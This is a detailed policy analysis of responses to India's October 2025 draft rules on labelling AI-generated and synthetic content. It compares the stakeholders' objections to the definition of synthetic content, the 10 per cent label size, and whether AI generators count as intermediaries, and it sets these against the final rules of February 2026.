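# Responses to India's October 2025 Draft Rules on Labelling Synthetic Content

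## The October 2025 draft and who responded to it

On 22 October 2025 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published draft amendments to the country's rules for online platforms. The draft would have required labels on "synthetically generated information" (SGI), its term for information that someone creates or alters by computer so that it reasonably appears authentic or true. MeitY's main concern was deepfakes, realistic fake video or audio of real people, but the draft covered much more, and much of the argument that followed was about its scope. Industry associations, digital rights groups, think tanks and lawyers commented over the next three weeks. MeitY notified the final rules on 10 February 2026, which came into force on 20 February.

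### The law behind the draft

India's main law on online services is the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act). It regulates "intermediaries", which are services that receive, store or transmit records on behalf of others, or provide a service related to those records. The statutory list, which appears in SFLC.in's *Comments on the Draft Amendments to the IT Rules, 2021*, includes telecom companies, search engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafes. A social network is an intermediary for what its users post.

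Section 79 of the Act protects intermediaries from liability for third-party content. This protection is commonly called safe harbour, and the Global Network Initiative (GNI), an international coalition on free expression and privacy, notes that it covers both civil and criminal liability. To qualify, an intermediary must either do no more than provide access to a communication system, or refrain from initiating a transmission, choosing who receives it, and selecting or modifying its contents. In both cases, it must also observe due diligence and follow the guidelines that the central government prescribes.

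MeitY can influence platforms through the due diligence condition. It sets out what due diligence means in the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021 (the IT Rules), which it had already amended in October 2022 and April 2023. A platform that ignores these rules risks losing safe harbour and being held liable in court for its users' posts. Rule 3 applies to intermediaries in general, and Rule 4 adds duties for significant social media intermediaries (SSMIs), which, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates, are social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India.

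MeitY can amend the IT Rules without passing a new Act, but the rules cannot go beyond what the Act permits. WITNESS (2025), an international human rights organisation that works with video, noted this limit in its submission. SFLC.in, a legal group that works on digital rights, went further and argued that the government would have to amend the Act to cover generative AI services such as ChatGPT.

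### Ways to mark and detect synthetic content

The draft also assumed some technology, such as provenance metadata, which is machine-readable data attached to a file that records how the file was made and edited. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains an open technical standard for this data. The Business Software Alliance explained in its submission (BSA, 2025) that a C2PA record can show when someone created a work, what edits followed and whether AI was used.

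A watermark is part of the content itself. It can be visible, like a logo in the corner of a picture, or a pattern that only software can read. A detection tool doesn't need a watermark. It estimates from a file's features whether AI generated or altered it, and can miss a fake or flag a genuine recording. The Data Security Council of India (DSCI), which the technology industry association Nasscom set up, judged detection, watermarking and provenance tools to be immature and easy to bypass.

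### What MeitY proposed, and why

In an explanatory note to the draft, MeitY wrote that viral deepfakes had shown how generative AI can create "convincing falsehoods". According to Metro Vaartha's *Govt proposes tighter rules for AI-content, deepfakes*, the ministry said these can be used to spread misinformation, damage reputations, manipulate or influence elections, and commit financial fraud. A legal commentary on Mondaq lists deepfake videos of public figures among the trends in the note.

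In a well-known case from November 2023, a video with the face of the actress Rashmika Mandanna on another woman's body spread across social media, and Delhi Police arrested its creator. *India's Draft SGI Rules*, Jain's commentary for the policy group DeepStrat, discusses the case alongside research that puts women at about 92 per cent of deepfake victims in the country. Lakshané and Sapni G K (2025) also addressed image-based abuse in *Comments on the draft amendment to the Information Technology*, which they sent to the ministry.

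The text of the draft, MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), is short. It would have made five changes:

- Rule 2(1)(wa) would define SGI, with "reasonably appears to be authentic or true" as the test.
- Rule 2(1A) would count SGI as "information" wherever the IT Rules deal with information used to commit an unlawful act.
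- A proviso to rule 3(1)(b) would let intermediaries remove certain harmful content, SGI included, without endangering their safe harbour.
- Rule 3(3) would make services that can create or alter SGI label it, across at least 10 per cent of the visual area or the first 10 per cent of an audio clip.
- Rule 4(1A) would make SSMIs ask users whether an upload is SGI, check the answer by technical means and label what turns out to be synthetic.

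The submissions do not all number these changes the same way. WITNESS uses the paragraph numbers of the amending document, so its "Rule 5" is what most other submissions call rule 4(1A).

Rule 2(1A) attracted less press attention than the label or the platform duties, but respondents disagreed sharply about it. Nishith Desai Associates read it as bringing SGI under the existing duties to make reasonable efforts against harmful posts, to remove content on a court order or government notification, and, for SSMIs, to trace and monitor certain unlawful material. The consumer organisation CUTS International supported the clause in *Comments on the Draft amendments to Information Technology* (Banerjee, 2025), arguing that it creates no new category of illegality, since a non-consensual sexual deepfake, for example, already counts as obscene material that violates someone's privacy. DSCI also read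 the existing rules as covering manipulated content, but opposed the clause because it would therefore add little except complexity.

WITNESS wanted the clause deleted because it feared that platforms would take down lawful AI-assisted work to protect themselves. The wording favours the milder reading, since the clause applies only where someone uses information "to commit an unlawful act". But WITNESS also considered the clause together with the removal proviso and a wide definition of SGI, and that combination does give a cautious platform a stronger incentive to remove content.

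### The consultation

MeitY first allowed fifteen days for comments, until 6 November. Stakeholders asked for more time. AVIA (2025), the Asia Video Industry Association, told the ministry that it had only limited time to consult its members and that changes of this kind should not be rushed. On 6 November, Nagar (2025) reported in *MeitY extends deadline for stakeholder comments on draft AI, deepfake content rules* that the ministry had extended the deadline to 13 November. This was too late to help some of the more careful respondents, since BSA had filed on 4 November and WITNESS filed on the 6th. The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), through which the big platforms made their case, used the extra week and filed late on the last day, according to Sharma (2025) in *Draft deepfake rules not practical*.

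The argument continued after the comment period closed. Lokmat Times' *Stakeholders flag concerns over blanket labelling in draft IT rules* (2025) describes a December meeting at which creators, lawyers, brand representatives and digital platforms objected to labelling everything alike. MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, publicly defended the plan while the rules were in legal vetting. In remarks carried by LexisNexis, he said that a label lets people examine content knowing that it is "not masquerading as the truth", and that the duties would fall on large technology companies that know how to carry them out. The final rules came about three months after comments closed, and platforms then had ten days to comply.

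### The respondents

Nearly all the respondents supported MeitY's aim but disagreed with how the draft pursued it. The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a digital rights group, objected most strongly. According to CADE's *IFF issues initial statement on India's draft information technology amendment rules, 2025*, IFF objected on grounds of censorship, loss of privacy and a chilling effect on lawful speech. A WITNESS blog post quotes IFF's Apar Gupta recommending that MeitY withdraw the draft.

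IAMAI's position came close to IFF's in effect, but its objections were about feasibility and duplication rather than rights. *AI content norms unimplementable* (Aryan, 2025) quotes its submission at length. IAMAI argued that the IT Act, the existing IT Rules and the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's criminal code, already deal with harmful synthetic content, so the ministry should stay neutral about technology and concentrate on removing unlawful content. That approach would have left little of the draft in place.

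Most of the others asked MeitY to narrow the text. Nasscom and BSA pressed for flexible rules in line with practice abroad, according to BABL AI's *India's Tech Industry Urges MeitY to Adopt Flexible Rules on AI-Generated Content* (2025). The think tank IGAP wanted clearer definitions, and duties that vary with risk, as Storyboard18's *IGAP flags overreach in MeitY's draft deepfake regulations, warns of pre-emptive censorship* reports. Only IT for Change (2025), an Indian non-profit that works on digital policy, made heavier platform duties its main request. It argued that labels do nothing about the recommendation algorithms that make harmful content go viral.

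| Respondent | Type of body | Date | Overall request | How the position is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFF | Digital rights group | Undated | Withdraw | CADE's summary and a quotation on the WITNESS blog |
| IAMAI | Internet industry association | 13 November 2025 | Drop measures specific to SGI and rely on existing law | Press reports by Aryan and Sharma |
| Nasscom | Technology industry association | Reported 13 November 2025 | Narrow: flexible labelling | BABL AI, relaying the Economic Times |
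| DSCI | Industry body for data protection | Undated | Narrow: duties by level of risk | Its own summary |
| BSA | Business software association | 4 November 2025 | Narrow: no compulsory visible label, business uses exempt | Full submission |
| AVIA | Video industry association | November 2025 | Narrow: concerns centred on the definitions | Its own submission |
| CUTS International | Consumer organisation | October 2025 | Narrow: keep the framework, grade it by harm and intent | Full submission |
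| IGAP | Policy think tank | Undated | Narrow: clearer terms, duties by risk | Storyboard18's report |
| SFLC.in | Digital rights legal group | After 24 October 2025 | Narrow: target specific harms | Its own published comments |
| WITNESS | International human rights organisation | 6 November 2025 | Narrow, delete two provisions, preferably replace with a separate law | Full submission |
| IT for Change | Digital policy non-profit | November 2025 | Add platform duties and pass a separate AI law | Full submission |

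The respondents listed under "narrow" disagree about whether the IT Rules are the right instrument at all. BSA, DSCI and CUTS International worked within the Rules and proposed better wording. WITNESS also proposed better wording, but only as a minimum. It wanted a dedicated law that would divide responsibility among AI developers, the companies that deploy their systems, and platforms. IT for Change wanted separate legislation because it feared that regulating AI generators as intermediaries would give them safe harbour for their own output. A shorter definition or a smaller label would satisfy much of what the first three asked for, but would not address the objection to using the IT Rules.

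Some respondents also had a stake in the remedies they proposed. BSA's members include Adobe, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, and many of them would benefit directly from its request to exempt content made within business software. BSA asked MeitY to accept C2PA as one way of complying, and WITNESS, which helped shape C2PA, recommended open standards of the same kind. Both know the standard first-hand, so they are useful sources on how it works but less impartial about whether India should adopt it.

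### What is on the public record

The evidence for these positions is uneven. Aryan quotes enough of IAMAI's submission to make its main arguments clear. Nasscom's position comes from a retelling of a newspaper report, which shows that it wanted flexibility but not what wording it would have accepted. The views of Meta, Google and other large platforms are recorded through their associations. A joint submission tends to hide differences among members, and the draft would have imposed different duties on companies that make AI tools, companies that host videos and companies that do both.

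MeitY does not appear to have published the comments or a reasoned reply to them. Its 30 March notice for the next consultation on the IT Rules, *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments to Information Technology* (2026), ruled out disclosing submissions at any stage. GNI had already complained in 2021, when the government issued the original IT Rules, that the government had never formally responded to a January 2019 consultation in which GNI had taken part. Without a reply, a match between a respondent's request and the final rules is consistent with influence but does not prove it, particularly where several bodies asked for the same thing.

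GNI had also objected in 2021 to extensive changes between the consultation draft and the rules that followed. IFF made a similar complaint in February 2026, protesting in NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* that the final rules contained sweeping prohibitions absent from the October draft. At least one major provision was new. The final rules give platforms three hours to remove flagged unlawful content, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*, and none of the five changes in the draft set such a deadline.

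The Election Commission of India had already set a three-hour limit in an advisory of 24 October 2025 on synthetic campaign material, which SFLC.in had praised as a stronger framework than MeitY's draft. But the advisory was addressed to parties, candidates and their campaign managers, so SFLC.in's praise is weak evidence of how it would view a three-hour deadline for every intermediary in the country. Respondents to the October draft had no occasion to comment on such a deadline.

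In April 2026, MeitY proposed a further change to how labels on SGI must appear and gave the public until 7 May to respond, as exchange4media's *IT Rules 2021 amendments* (2026) reported.

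## Objections to the definition of synthetic content

The draft would have required labels only on synthetically generated information (SGI), so the definition of SGI in rule 2(1)(wa) determined how much ordinary material would need a label. Industry bodies and rights groups mostly agreed that the definition was too wide. They disagreed about what was missing from it, and some of the replacements they proposed were no better than the original.

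### How the draft definition worked

MeitY defines synthetically generated information (SGI) as information "artificially or algorithmically created, generated, modified or altered using a computer resource" such that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". The definition doesn't mention AI, deception or harm.

Almost every digital file passes the production test, because brightening a picture on a phone or compressing a video alters it algorithmically. Only the appearance test could separate deepfakes from other files, and it does this badly because genuine content also appears authentic.

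A wedding photograph is SGI if the photographer has corrected its colours, because it has been altered by computer and looks authentic, the wedding having really happened. An interview recording is also SGI once someone has removed the background hum. If a chatbot summarises a news article, a computer has created the text, and a competent summary appears true. The summary is therefore SGI too, provided that the definition covers text, which is how Banerjee read it in the submission for CUTS International. An obvious parody, such as a crude animation of a politician singing about potholes, is also made by computer, but it falls outside the definition because no reasonable viewer would take it for real footage.

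In the submission that Aryan quotes, IAMAI used similar examples to argue that looking authentic is a poor guide to whether something deceives. It pointed out that a colour-corrected photograph or denoised audio track looks or sounds authentic without misleading anyone, while satire and parody can be "inauthentic" by design and equally harmless.

According to CADE, IFF thought the definition could include satire, parody, remix videos and harmless image edits, and so cover nearly all online content. But the draft covered only content that appeared authentic or true, which excluded obvious parody. IFF had a stronger case on realistic parody. A cloned voice of a minister reading an absurd speech may sound authentic even to listeners who get the joke, and the draft did not require the content to appear true as well.

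### Objections from industry and civil society

IGAP told the ministry that the draft had no "materiality threshold", a minimum degree of change that an edit must reach to count as synthetic content. According to Storyboard18, IGAP thought the draft could cover edits such as autocorrect, translation and background blur. IGAP also compared the draft unfavourably with the rules in the EU, China and South Korea, which it said defined synthetic content more narrowly and exempted parody, satire and art.

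BSA objected that the definition did not account for intent, degree or risk. It argued that treating cropping, resizing, video compression and text summarisation as synthetic would divert platforms' resources from harmful material. IAMAI seems to have regarded the definition's breadth as a drafting error. Financial Express' *IAMAI flags 'overreach' risk in draft AI labelling rules* (2025) quotes its warning that the definition could "unintentionally sweep in benign content".

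DSCI argued that a definition based on how content appears leads to classification by perception instead of by objective criteria. IAMAI likewise called the wording "vague and highly subjective" and expected it to create uncertainty among both platforms and creators. Nasscom's reported comments dealt with flexible labelling, so the nearest indication of its view on this clause is the objection from DSCI, which it set up.

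Courts routinely decide what a reasonable person would think, so subjectivity alone is not a strong objection. But a court judges one case after the event, with evidence and argument. Under the draft, a large platform would have had to make the same judgement about every upload before publishing it.

SFLC.in overstated the definition's scope when it wrote that it included every instance in which a computer had any role in generating or modifying information. This omits the requirement that the information appear authentic. The mistake makes little difference to SFLC.in's examples, because upscaled pictures and rewritten text usually do appear authentic. Its concern was that platforms unsure of the boundary would censor such content.

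Creators made the same complaint, drawing on their own work, at the closed-door roundtable that The Dialogue, a New Delhi technology policy think tank, held in December 2025. "There is a clear difference between AI-authored content and AI-enhanced content," the content creator Tuheena Raj said, according to Lokmat Times. Raj said that almost everything in the industry is now AI-enhanced, and that an "AI" banner on a video that used AI only for captions or clean-up would damage the creator's credibility. Advertising representatives said they already use AI for scripts, editing, localisation and testing. This account comes from the organisers' press release, so it is better evidence of what concerned creators than of how many shared those concerns.

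The distinction between enhanced and authored content explains why a single label for everything would mislead viewers, but it would not work as a legal definition. The Rashmika Mandanna deepfake altered real footage, so in a sense it was also enhanced rather than authored. A small edit can completely change a video's meaning, and a cartoon made entirely by AI may deceive nobody. Raj's own proposal accounted for this by reserving strong labels mainly for finance, health, political messaging and deepfakes, regardless of how much AI was involved.

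### Competing definitions

CUTS International kept most of the draft's wording. Banerjee proposed replacing "reasonably appears to be" with "intended to appear", which would move responsibility from viewers, who may not be able to spot a fake, to the people who create and spread it. Banerjee also proposed adding "or any part thereof", because many harmful fakes mix real and synthetic elements. This would have changed little, since the draft already covered information that someone had "modified or altered".

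A bigger flaw in CUTS's new intent test is that it doesn't distinguish between intending something to look authentic and intending to deceive. A wedding photographer intends a corrected picture to look authentic, so CUTS's definition, read literally, still covers it. CUTS would have left the distinction to accompanying guidelines, which would have included edited professional images among their harmless examples.

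WITNESS rewrote the clause to require that automated processes "materially influence the content's form or meaning" and be "intended, or reasonably likely, to mislead users" about its origin or authenticity. An explanation attached to the definition exempts accessibility tools, assisted editing, restoration, translation and captioning, unless they materially alter the meaning or are likely to deceive. It also exempts artistic, satirical, journalistic, educational and research uses that make their context clear.

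BSA proposed a shorter test, covering content "intended or likely to mislead or cause harm". It would have excluded benign or incidental changes and anything generated within enterprise business environments. Because the test includes harm, it would cover a sexual deepfake that its maker openly describes as fake. WITNESS's definition might not, since such a video misleads nobody about its origin. However, BSA's business exclusion depends on where content is made rather than who sees it, so it could exempt a realistic video that is produced inside a company and later ends up on social media.

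DSCI wanted obligations to vary with risk. Its high-risk tier included realistic impersonation, election manipulation, simulated financial fraud, non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. For these it suggested visible labels, provenance data, priority flagging and auditable detection. It suggested lighter measures, such as contextual labels, for satire that people might take as fact and for synthetic product endorsements. The tiers depend mostly on what the content shows, which a platform can observe. But they group material that platforms should remove, such as child sexual abuse material, with material that a label could make acceptable.

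The table below applies each proposal to three cases. In the third, someone who believes a convincing deepfake is real forwards it to others.

| Proposal | Colour-corrected photograph | Obvious parody | Deepfake forwarded in good faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeitY's draft | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| CUTS International | Covered on a literal reading | Not covered | Depends on the intent behind it |
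| WITNESS | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| BSA | Not covered | Not covered unless likely to harm | Covered |
| DSCI | No tier specified | No tier specified | High risk if it impersonates someone |

Banerjee also proposed a "harm-plus-intent" threshold for enforcing the rules on unlawful content, which would require some indication that whoever modified the content meant to deceive, mislead or cause harm. The hardest case for an intent test is a forwarded deepfake. Suppose a satirist clones a chief minister's voice for a sketch and publishes it with a disclaimer. A copy then circulates without the disclaimer, and a viewer who believes it uploads it again. The clip now deceives people, but it might not meet the threshold because neither the satirist nor the viewer meant to deceive anyone.

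Even when the maker meant to deceive, a platform usually can't tell. It has a file, an account and perhaps a caption to judge from, and the account may belong to someone with no direct connection to the maker. Banerjee acknowledged that intent is difficult to establish, especially at scale.

WITNESS and BSA avoid this problem because their definitions also cover content that is *likely* to mislead. WITNESS described its proposal as focusing on intent to deceive, but the likelihood test matters more. It doesn't remove the subjectivity that DSCI and IAMAI complained about, since someone must still predict how an audience will react. But predicting whether content will mislead is a better test than predicting whether it will look authentic, because edits such as colour correction make a photograph look authentic but rarely mislead anyone.

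### Whether India needed a new category

IAMAI, which opposed any measures specific to SGI, argued that a separate "cross-cutting" clause could lead to inconsistent enforcement. WITNESS thought India's laws on defamation, fraud, sexual exploitation and election integrity were enough to deal with AI-generated harms. It suggested that MeitY work with other ministries to clarify how those laws apply, instead of adding rule 2(1A), the clause that counts SGI as "information" used to commit an unlawful act.

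IFF argued that the draft contradicted the government's own earlier position. The *Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development*, which the government released for consultation earlier in 2025, had found the existing legal framework sufficient for handling malicious synthetic media. This finding makes it harder for MeitY to claim that harmful deepfakes fall outside the law. It has less bearing on labelling, because labels also inform people about lawful synthetic content.

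The claim that existing law suffices is therefore much stronger against rule 2(1A) than against the whole draft. Fraud is illegal with or without a cloned voice, but a law against fraud doesn't require anyone to disclose that a harmless, realistic video was computer-generated. WITNESS accepted this difference, since it wanted new transparency legislation but opposed a new clause on unlawful acts. IAMAI's position is less consistent. It told the ministry that existing law already covered every aspect of synthetic content, but if that were true, the draft would have required little new of its members.

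CUTS International welcomed rule 2(1A) because it would remove doubt about whether the existing duties apply to AI-generated material. The benefit is modest, since a deepfake video is already information in the ordinary sense. Rule 4(2) of the IT Rules deals with tracing the originator of a message. Banerjee argued that the clause's inclusion of SGI there should create no new powers, and that any tracing should remain exceptional and subject to judicial oversight, necessity and proportionality. IFF was more worried about applying rule 4(2) to SGI, which it thought raised further concerns about encrypted communications.

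Banerjee also doubted that a definition would do much against AI-generated child abuse imagery. Rule 4(4) already deals with proactive detection of such material, and CUTS agreed that the rule should cover synthetic versions. But CUTS wanted separate protocols for faster removal, shared lists of known files and cooperation with child safety organisations.

SFLC.in preferred the approach of the Election Commission's advisory of 24 October 2025, because it addresses a particular harm, whereas the draft regulated synthetic content of every kind. The advisory requires labels on synthetic campaign material and bars campaigns from using unlawful content that misrepresents a person's identity, appearance or voice without consent. Parties must also keep internal records of all their AI-generated material, with timestamps and details of who created it.

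The advisory is more precise, but it is also easier to apply. A party that commissions a video can find out how its contractors made it and whether the person shown agreed, which a platform that receives the same video from a stranger usually can't do. A test based on consent also does little about a fabricated event with no identifiable person in it, such as a fake explosion.

### The definition in the final rules

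The final rules keep the draft's production test almost unchanged but add several conditions. According to SCC Online (2026), SGI now covers only audio, visual or audio-visual information. The information must appear "real, authentic or true" and show a person or event that viewers cannot, or probably would not, tell apart from the real thing.

The definition in the final rules is longer, but the added conditions mostly narrow its scope, although a commentary on the rules, *Regulating Artificially Generated Media*, describes it as "significantly expanded". For example, a realistic picture of an empty beach may now fall outside the definition because it shows neither a person nor, on most readings, an event. A photorealistic portrait of someone who doesn't exist probably still counts, since a viewer could not tell it from a picture of a real person.

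The rules also exclude three kinds of activity:

- Routine or good-faith editing, including colour adjustment, noise reduction, transcription and compression, if it does not materially alter or misrepresent the substance, context or meaning.
- Routine or good-faith preparation of documents, presentations, training materials and research outputs, including hypothetical or template content, if it creates no false document or electronic record.
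- Use of computers solely to improve accessibility, clarity, quality, translation or searchability, without altering any material part of the original.

India TV (2026) reports that MeitY gave further examples in an FAQ, including removing background noise from a recording, transcribing an interview and reducing a file's size for upload.

These changes settle three of the four examples. The colour-corrected photograph and the denoised recording are exempt if the edits don't change the meaning. The AI-generated summary is outside the definition because it is text, though Freshfields notes that existing duties still apply to unlawful text. The final rules do not include the parody exemption that WITNESS and IGAP wanted. An obvious cartoon remains outside the definition because nobody would mistake it for reality, but a realistic parody may need a label even if its context makes the joke clear.

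MeitY's plain-language explanation describes SGI as media that can resemble a real person or event "in a way that may deceive viewers". That phrase offers satirists some help, but they could not rely on it with much confidence because the definition itself does not require deception.

The exemption for routine edits matches what IAMAI, BSA and IGAP asked for, and its condition about material changes supplies the threshold that IGAP found missing. The accessibility exemption is close to WITNESS's proposal. MeitY did not adopt CUTS's intent test, so a deepfake is still SGI even if the person forwarding it believes it is real. Good faith matters only in the exemptions, and a routine edit can qualify for one without it. MeitY also kept the element of perception that DSCI had criticised, so platforms must still judge what viewers are likely to find indistinguishable from reality.

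The definition also omits DSCI's risk tiers, but the final rules do separate content by harm. Services that offer tools for making SGI must block certain unlawful kinds, such as child sexual abuse material and deceptive depictions of real people or events, and label the rest. Despite the objections from WITNESS and DSCI, MeitY kept the clarification in rule 2(1A), as Bar and Bench (2026) reports.

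After the final rules took effect, BSA (2026) wrote to the ministry in March 2026 to ask for a review within three to five months and to argue that provenance duties should apply only to consumer-facing audio and visual content. It opposed extending the duties to AI-generated text, which the final definition already excludes, and gave the example of someone who uses AI to edit an email or translate a document. Its remaining objection to the definition's scope was the lack of a general exclusion for business-to-business settings, where it said companies could develop authentication methods suited to their own uses. The exemption for documents and presentations covers some business-to-business work, but not a realistic synthetic video that one company makes for another.

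## Objections to the 10 per cent label and to who must apply it

Rule 3(3) of the draft set out how services would have to mark SGI. Few respondents supported the fixed label size, and MeitY later dropped it. Respondents disagreed more about what should replace it, and about whether the IT Rules could bind the companies whose AI models produce the content.

### What rule 3(3) required

The rule applied to any intermediary offering a "computer resource" with which users could create or alter SGI. Under the text that WITNESS reproduced in its submission, such a service had to:

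1. attach a prominent label, or permanent unique metadata or another identifier, to every piece of SGI
2. display this mark visibly, or make it audible, on or within the content
3. make a visual mark cover at least 10 per cent of the surface area, or play an audio mark during the first 10 per cent of the recording
4. ensure that people could use the mark to recognise the content immediately as SGI made with that service
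5. not enable anyone to modify, suppress or remove the mark.

BSA pointed out that the display requirement removes the choice the draft appears to give services between a label and metadata, because metadata sits inside a file where viewers can't see it. A company could comply with metadata only by printing it across the picture, which would turn it into a label. The wording supports this reading, since the duty to display applied to the "label, metadata or identifier" alike.

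A 1920 by 1080 image contains 2,073,600 pixels, so the label would have covered 207,360 of them. The table shows what the rule would have meant for other content.

| Content | What 10 per cent amounts to |
|---|---|
| Image, 1920 by 1080 pixels | A full-width bar 108 pixels high |
| Vertical phone video, 1080 by 1920 pixels | A full-width bar 192 pixels high |
| 15-second audio clip | 1.5 seconds |
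| Ten-minute recording | One minute |
| Three-hour podcast | 18 minutes |

Banerjee's submission for CUTS International gave the example of a ten-minute recording and warned that a one-minute disclosure could confuse listeners or put them off. But the draft required the disclosure "during" the first tenth of the recording, which could also mean at some point within it. On that reading, a podcast could comply with a three-second announcement near the start. Short clips are a problem on either reading, because the first tenth of a 15-second clip lasts 1.5 seconds, which is barely enough time to say that the clip is AI-generated.

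### The case against a fixed size

Banerjee accepted that a large label might deter people from removing it, but thought it would spoil detailed images. The CUTS submission illustrated this with a news photograph before and after an AI tool had adjusted its colour balance and sharpness. Banerjee argued that a label across a tenth of the edited version could make viewers doubt the whole picture without any real benefit. This objection depends largely on the draft's definition being wide enough to cover such edits, since a label on a fabricated scene would be meant to make viewers doubt all of it.

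The objection about formats would remain even with a narrower definition. AZB & Partners (2025), an Indian law firm, considered text, moving graphics and memes inherently unsuited to a 10 per cent overlay. Text is the hardest case, since a paragraph copied into an email has no fixed surface area.

CUTS and DSCI worried about smaller companies. Banerjee expected permanent labels to impose technical, financial and reputational burdens on startups and non-commercial creators, and suggested free software toolkits to reduce them. CUTS also asked for a regulatory impact assessment before the full rollout and a review within 12 months. It offered to prepare about ten labelled examples for MeitY and to interview creators, small firms, platforms and consumer advocates. The examples would show what the labels look like in practice, but ten are too few to measure how audiences react.

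Jain compared three further submissions, from IFF, DeepStrat and the AI Knowledge Consortium (AIKC), and found that all three rejected the fixed percentage. AIKC called it technically arbitrary and preferred that companies report how they meet general principles, similar to the sustainability reporting that India's securities regulator requires. DeepStrat wanted disclosures suited to each format. Jain disclosed that DeepStrat belongs to AIKC, so the agreement between these two carries less weight.

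IGAP told the ministry that the 10 per cent rule was excessive and unlike any global precedent, according to Storyboard18. WITNESS similarly noted that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets no numerical requirement for labels, and that California's AB 853 doesn't require visible labels at all. China's national labelling standard, in force since September 2025, is closer to the Indian draft because it sets a minimum label size, but that minimum is much smaller. The text of a label on an image must be at least 5 per cent as tall as the image's shorter side. On a 1920 by 1080 image, the characters must be at least 54 pixels high, and a label of four square characters at that height would cover less than 1 per cent of the picture.

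### Metadata, watermarks and icons

BSA wanted MeitY to drop the requirement for visible labels and accept machine-readable marks instead. It argued that people can remove visible labels with basic editing tools. It also said that labels make content less enjoyable, which would put Indian works at a disadvantage against those from countries without such a rule. DeepStrat and AIKC also prioritized embedded metadata over visible labels.

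IGAP noted that platforms often strip metadata when users upload a file, that editing can defeat watermarks, and that no available technique is tamper-proof or works across all platforms. SFLC.in likewise objected that no identifier is certain to remain as content moves between platforms, and that a rule requiring permanence without specifying how to achieve it could therefore be applied arbitrarily.

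BSA nonetheless described the C2PA approach as "secure, indelible provenance" because it combines metadata with invisible watermarks and digital fingerprints (signatures that software computes from the content). If a file loses its metadata, a watermark or fingerprint may still lead back to the original record. The combination is therefore more durable than metadata alone, but "indelible" is too strong, and the system helps only if the receiving platform checks for the watermark or fingerprint.

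Viewers can't see even intact metadata until an app displays it. WITNESS's proposal dealt with this better than BSA's. It would have required tamper-evident metadata or an invisible identifier, plus a visible or audible sign suited to the content, such as an icon that points to the provenance record. A viewer would know at once that a record exists and could then find out how someone used AI, which a plain "AI" banner doesn't explain. Because WITNESS feared that permanent identifiers could be used to track people, its draft limited the metadata to tools and processes unless the creator consented to include personal details.

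BSA also objected to the ban on "enabling" the removal of labels. It agreed that platforms should not strip watermarks or metadata, but argued that this ban would make AI developers police what their customers do. A developer might have to write labelling duties into every licence and monitor whether downstream users comply. The word "enabling" could also cover ordinary software, since any tool that crops a picture can cut off a label. BSA proposed deleting the ban, which would also have allowed a service to offer a button for removing labels. A ban limited to features designed to remove labels would have met most of BSA's concern.

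### Whether labels change what people believe

IT for Change cited research finding that labels have limited influence on how persuasive or accurate people find content. It added that labelling some misinformation tends to make people find the unlabelled misinformation more accurate. DSCI similarly wrote that studies indicate visible labels may do little against misinformation and may create confusion or misplaced trust.

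The side effect matters for rule 3(3) because some synthetic content would always have escaped labelling. IFF argued that determined bad actors were unlikely to comply, according to CADE. The draft partly addressed this by placing the duty on the tool's provider instead of its user, so a mainstream app would have labelled a fraudster's video automatically. But a fraudster who used a non-compliant tool or removed the label would have had an unlabelled video to show to viewers who had learned to expect labels on fakes.

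Research on misinformation labels is less conclusive about AI labels, because a warning that a claim is false gives different information from a notice that a picture is AI-generated. People can illustrate a true story with AI-generated video or a lie with a genuine recording. IT for Change sensibly concluded that determining whether content is false, harmful or unlawful matters more than whether it is synthetic.

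MeitY's secretary made a more modest case in LexisNexis' *AI labelling rules nearing finalisation, says IT Secretary S. Krishnan*, arguing that a label lets people examine content. A label can do this even if the content remains just as persuasive. Someone who learns that a campaign video is synthetic may still agree with its message, but no longer takes it as a record of a real event.

Krishnan also argued that large technology firms have the means to comply, but this doesn't address the objections from CUTS and DSCI. Rule 3(3) had no size threshold, unlike the duty to verify users' declarations, which applied only to SSMIs. A three-person startup with a photo-editing app would have had the same labelling duty as Google.

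### Compelled speech

IFF and IGAP also objected on constitutional grounds. Article 19(1)(a) of the Indian Constitution guarantees freedom of speech and expression, and IGAP argued that this includes a right not to convey a message the state imposes, particularly when the content is lawful and deceives nobody. IFF called the label compelled speech and compared it with the censorship of cinema and streaming services. Jain reports that IFF also called the label a prior restraint, meaning a restriction that takes effect before publication. That description fits poorly, since a creator could still publish the work with the label.

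In *Motion Picture Association v. Union of India* (1999), the Supreme Court rejected cinema operators' challenge to a duty to show educational and documentary films approved by the government. It reasoned that a compulsory message doesn't violate free speech if it helps people make informed decisions, and gave ingredient lists and cigarette warnings as examples. But forcing someone to carry propaganda or a distorted point of view may violate free speech.

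This reasoning weakens a general objection to AI labels. A notice that a realistic video of a politician is synthetic resembles an ingredient list, because it gives viewers a relevant fact about what they are watching. The objection is much stronger for the colour-corrected wedding photograph, because a compulsory label marking it as synthetically generated would falsely suggest that the scene was invented. The constitutional argument therefore depended heavily on how broad the definition was, and less on how much of a creator's work the label would cover.

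### Whether AI generators are intermediaries

Rule 3(3) applied to intermediaries, but it was unclear whether companies such as OpenAI are intermediaries when their models generate content. SFLC.in argued that they are not, and that the Act itself would therefore need amending. The Act defines an "originator" as someone who sends, generates, stores or transmits a message, and excludes intermediaries from that definition. SFLC.in concluded that an intermediary cannot itself generate content, which ChatGPT, Perplexity and Claude do in response to users' prompts.

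The argument works better for some services than others. The definition of an intermediary includes services related to another person's record, which fits a tool that brightens a user's own video quite well but is a poor fit for a chatbot that writes an essay from a one-line prompt.

The government has since declined to give a single answer. *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), by the news agency ANI, reports that Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for electronics and information technology, told Parliament in July 2026 that an AI service's status depends on its nature and functions. Prasada was also asked about separate guidelines to distinguish systems that generate content from those that give access to other people's, but his reply, as ANI reports it, did not draw that distinction. Krishnan had been less cautious in January, when he named ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini among the tools whose providers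 would have obligations.

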